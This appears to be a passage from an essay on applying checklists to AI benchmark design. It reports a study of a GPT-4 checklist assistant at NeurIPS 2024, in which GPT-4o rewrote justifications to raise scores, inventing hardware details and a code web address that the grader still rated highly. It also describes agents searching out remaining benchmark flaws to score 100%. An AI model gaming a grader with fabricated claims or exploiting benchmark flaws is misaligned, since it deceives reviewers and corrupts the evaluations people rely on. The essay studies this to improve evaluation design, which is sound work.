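Checking thousands of answers by hand takes a lot of work, so an AI model is an obvious alternative. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested an assistant built on GPT-4 at NeurIPS 2024. Authors could submit their paper and completed checklist to it. For each of the 15 questions, the assistant compared the answer and the author's justification with the paper, suggested improvements and gave a score. Only the authors saw the results.

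About 70% of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using it said they would change their paper or checklist. The most common complaint was inaccuracy, raised by 20 of the 52 who described problems. Of the 35 responses that described planned changes, 14 mentioned improving the checklist justifications, while only six mentioned adding details about experiments, data or computing. Fuller justifications can help readers but don't necessarily improve the research.

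Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether authors could raise their scores without changing the paper. They had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications up to three times using the assistant's feedback, and kept the highest-scoring version of each answer. Because a high score could be luck, they had each chosen answer scored three more times. Across 234 papers, average scores still rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

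Some of the new justifications were false. GPT-4o described hardware that the paper didn't mention and made up a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks. The assistant had the text of the paper but couldn't open links. This was grader gaming applied to a checklist, using the same kind of repeated feedback as the random-guess attack on a leaderboard.

### What carries over to benchmark design

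In the cases where completed checklists did not match actual practice, the people filling them in wanted a good result, and nobody tested their answers. Benchmark designers who assess their own work with ABC or the Agent-Eval Checklist are in a similar position, because they want others to use the benchmark.

An outside reviewer doesn't have that motive but can still be wrong. ABC's reviewers judged that several benchmarks kept answers away from agents, but later exploits reached those answers. A "yes" on a checklist is more useful with evidence another person can reproduce, such as a null agent's score or a log of failed attempts to open the answer files.

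The cost of a false answer matters too. Suppose that testing an item properly takes a designer c days, and that a false "yes" costs L days of repairs and repeated evaluations if an auditor finds it. If auditors check a random share a of the answers and always recognise a false one, skipping the test saves the designer time on average unless

a × L > c.

With a two-day test and a 20-day penalty, auditors would have to check more than 10% of answers. If they recognised only half of the false answers, they would have to check more than 20%. Designers also need to be able to answer "no" and explain why without losing the chance to publish, or they have the same reason as the nurses to tick every box.

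### Where benchmarks differ from surgery

Partially following a checklist can help much less in benchmark design than in surgery, because an AI agent, unlike an infection, may search for whatever was missed. Suppose a benchmark has 20 flaws, each of which would let an agent pass every task, and a checklist removes 18 of them. This could prevent most of the gaming if agents only stumbled on flaws at random, but an agent that searches until it finds one of the remaining two can still score 100%.

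The surgical checklist reminds trained staff of steps they already know, but a benchmark's designers may never have heard of the exploit that breaks it.

Unlike surgeons, who can't repeat an operation, benchmark designers can rerun a test to find out whether a skipped checklist step mattered.

Hospitals have a better measure of the final result than most benchmarks do. Urbach and colleagues could compare near-perfect compliance figures with deaths, which the province recorded separately from the checklist. Most benchmarks have no independent record of gaming, but attacks by outsiders and reviews of randomly chosen transcripts could supply one.
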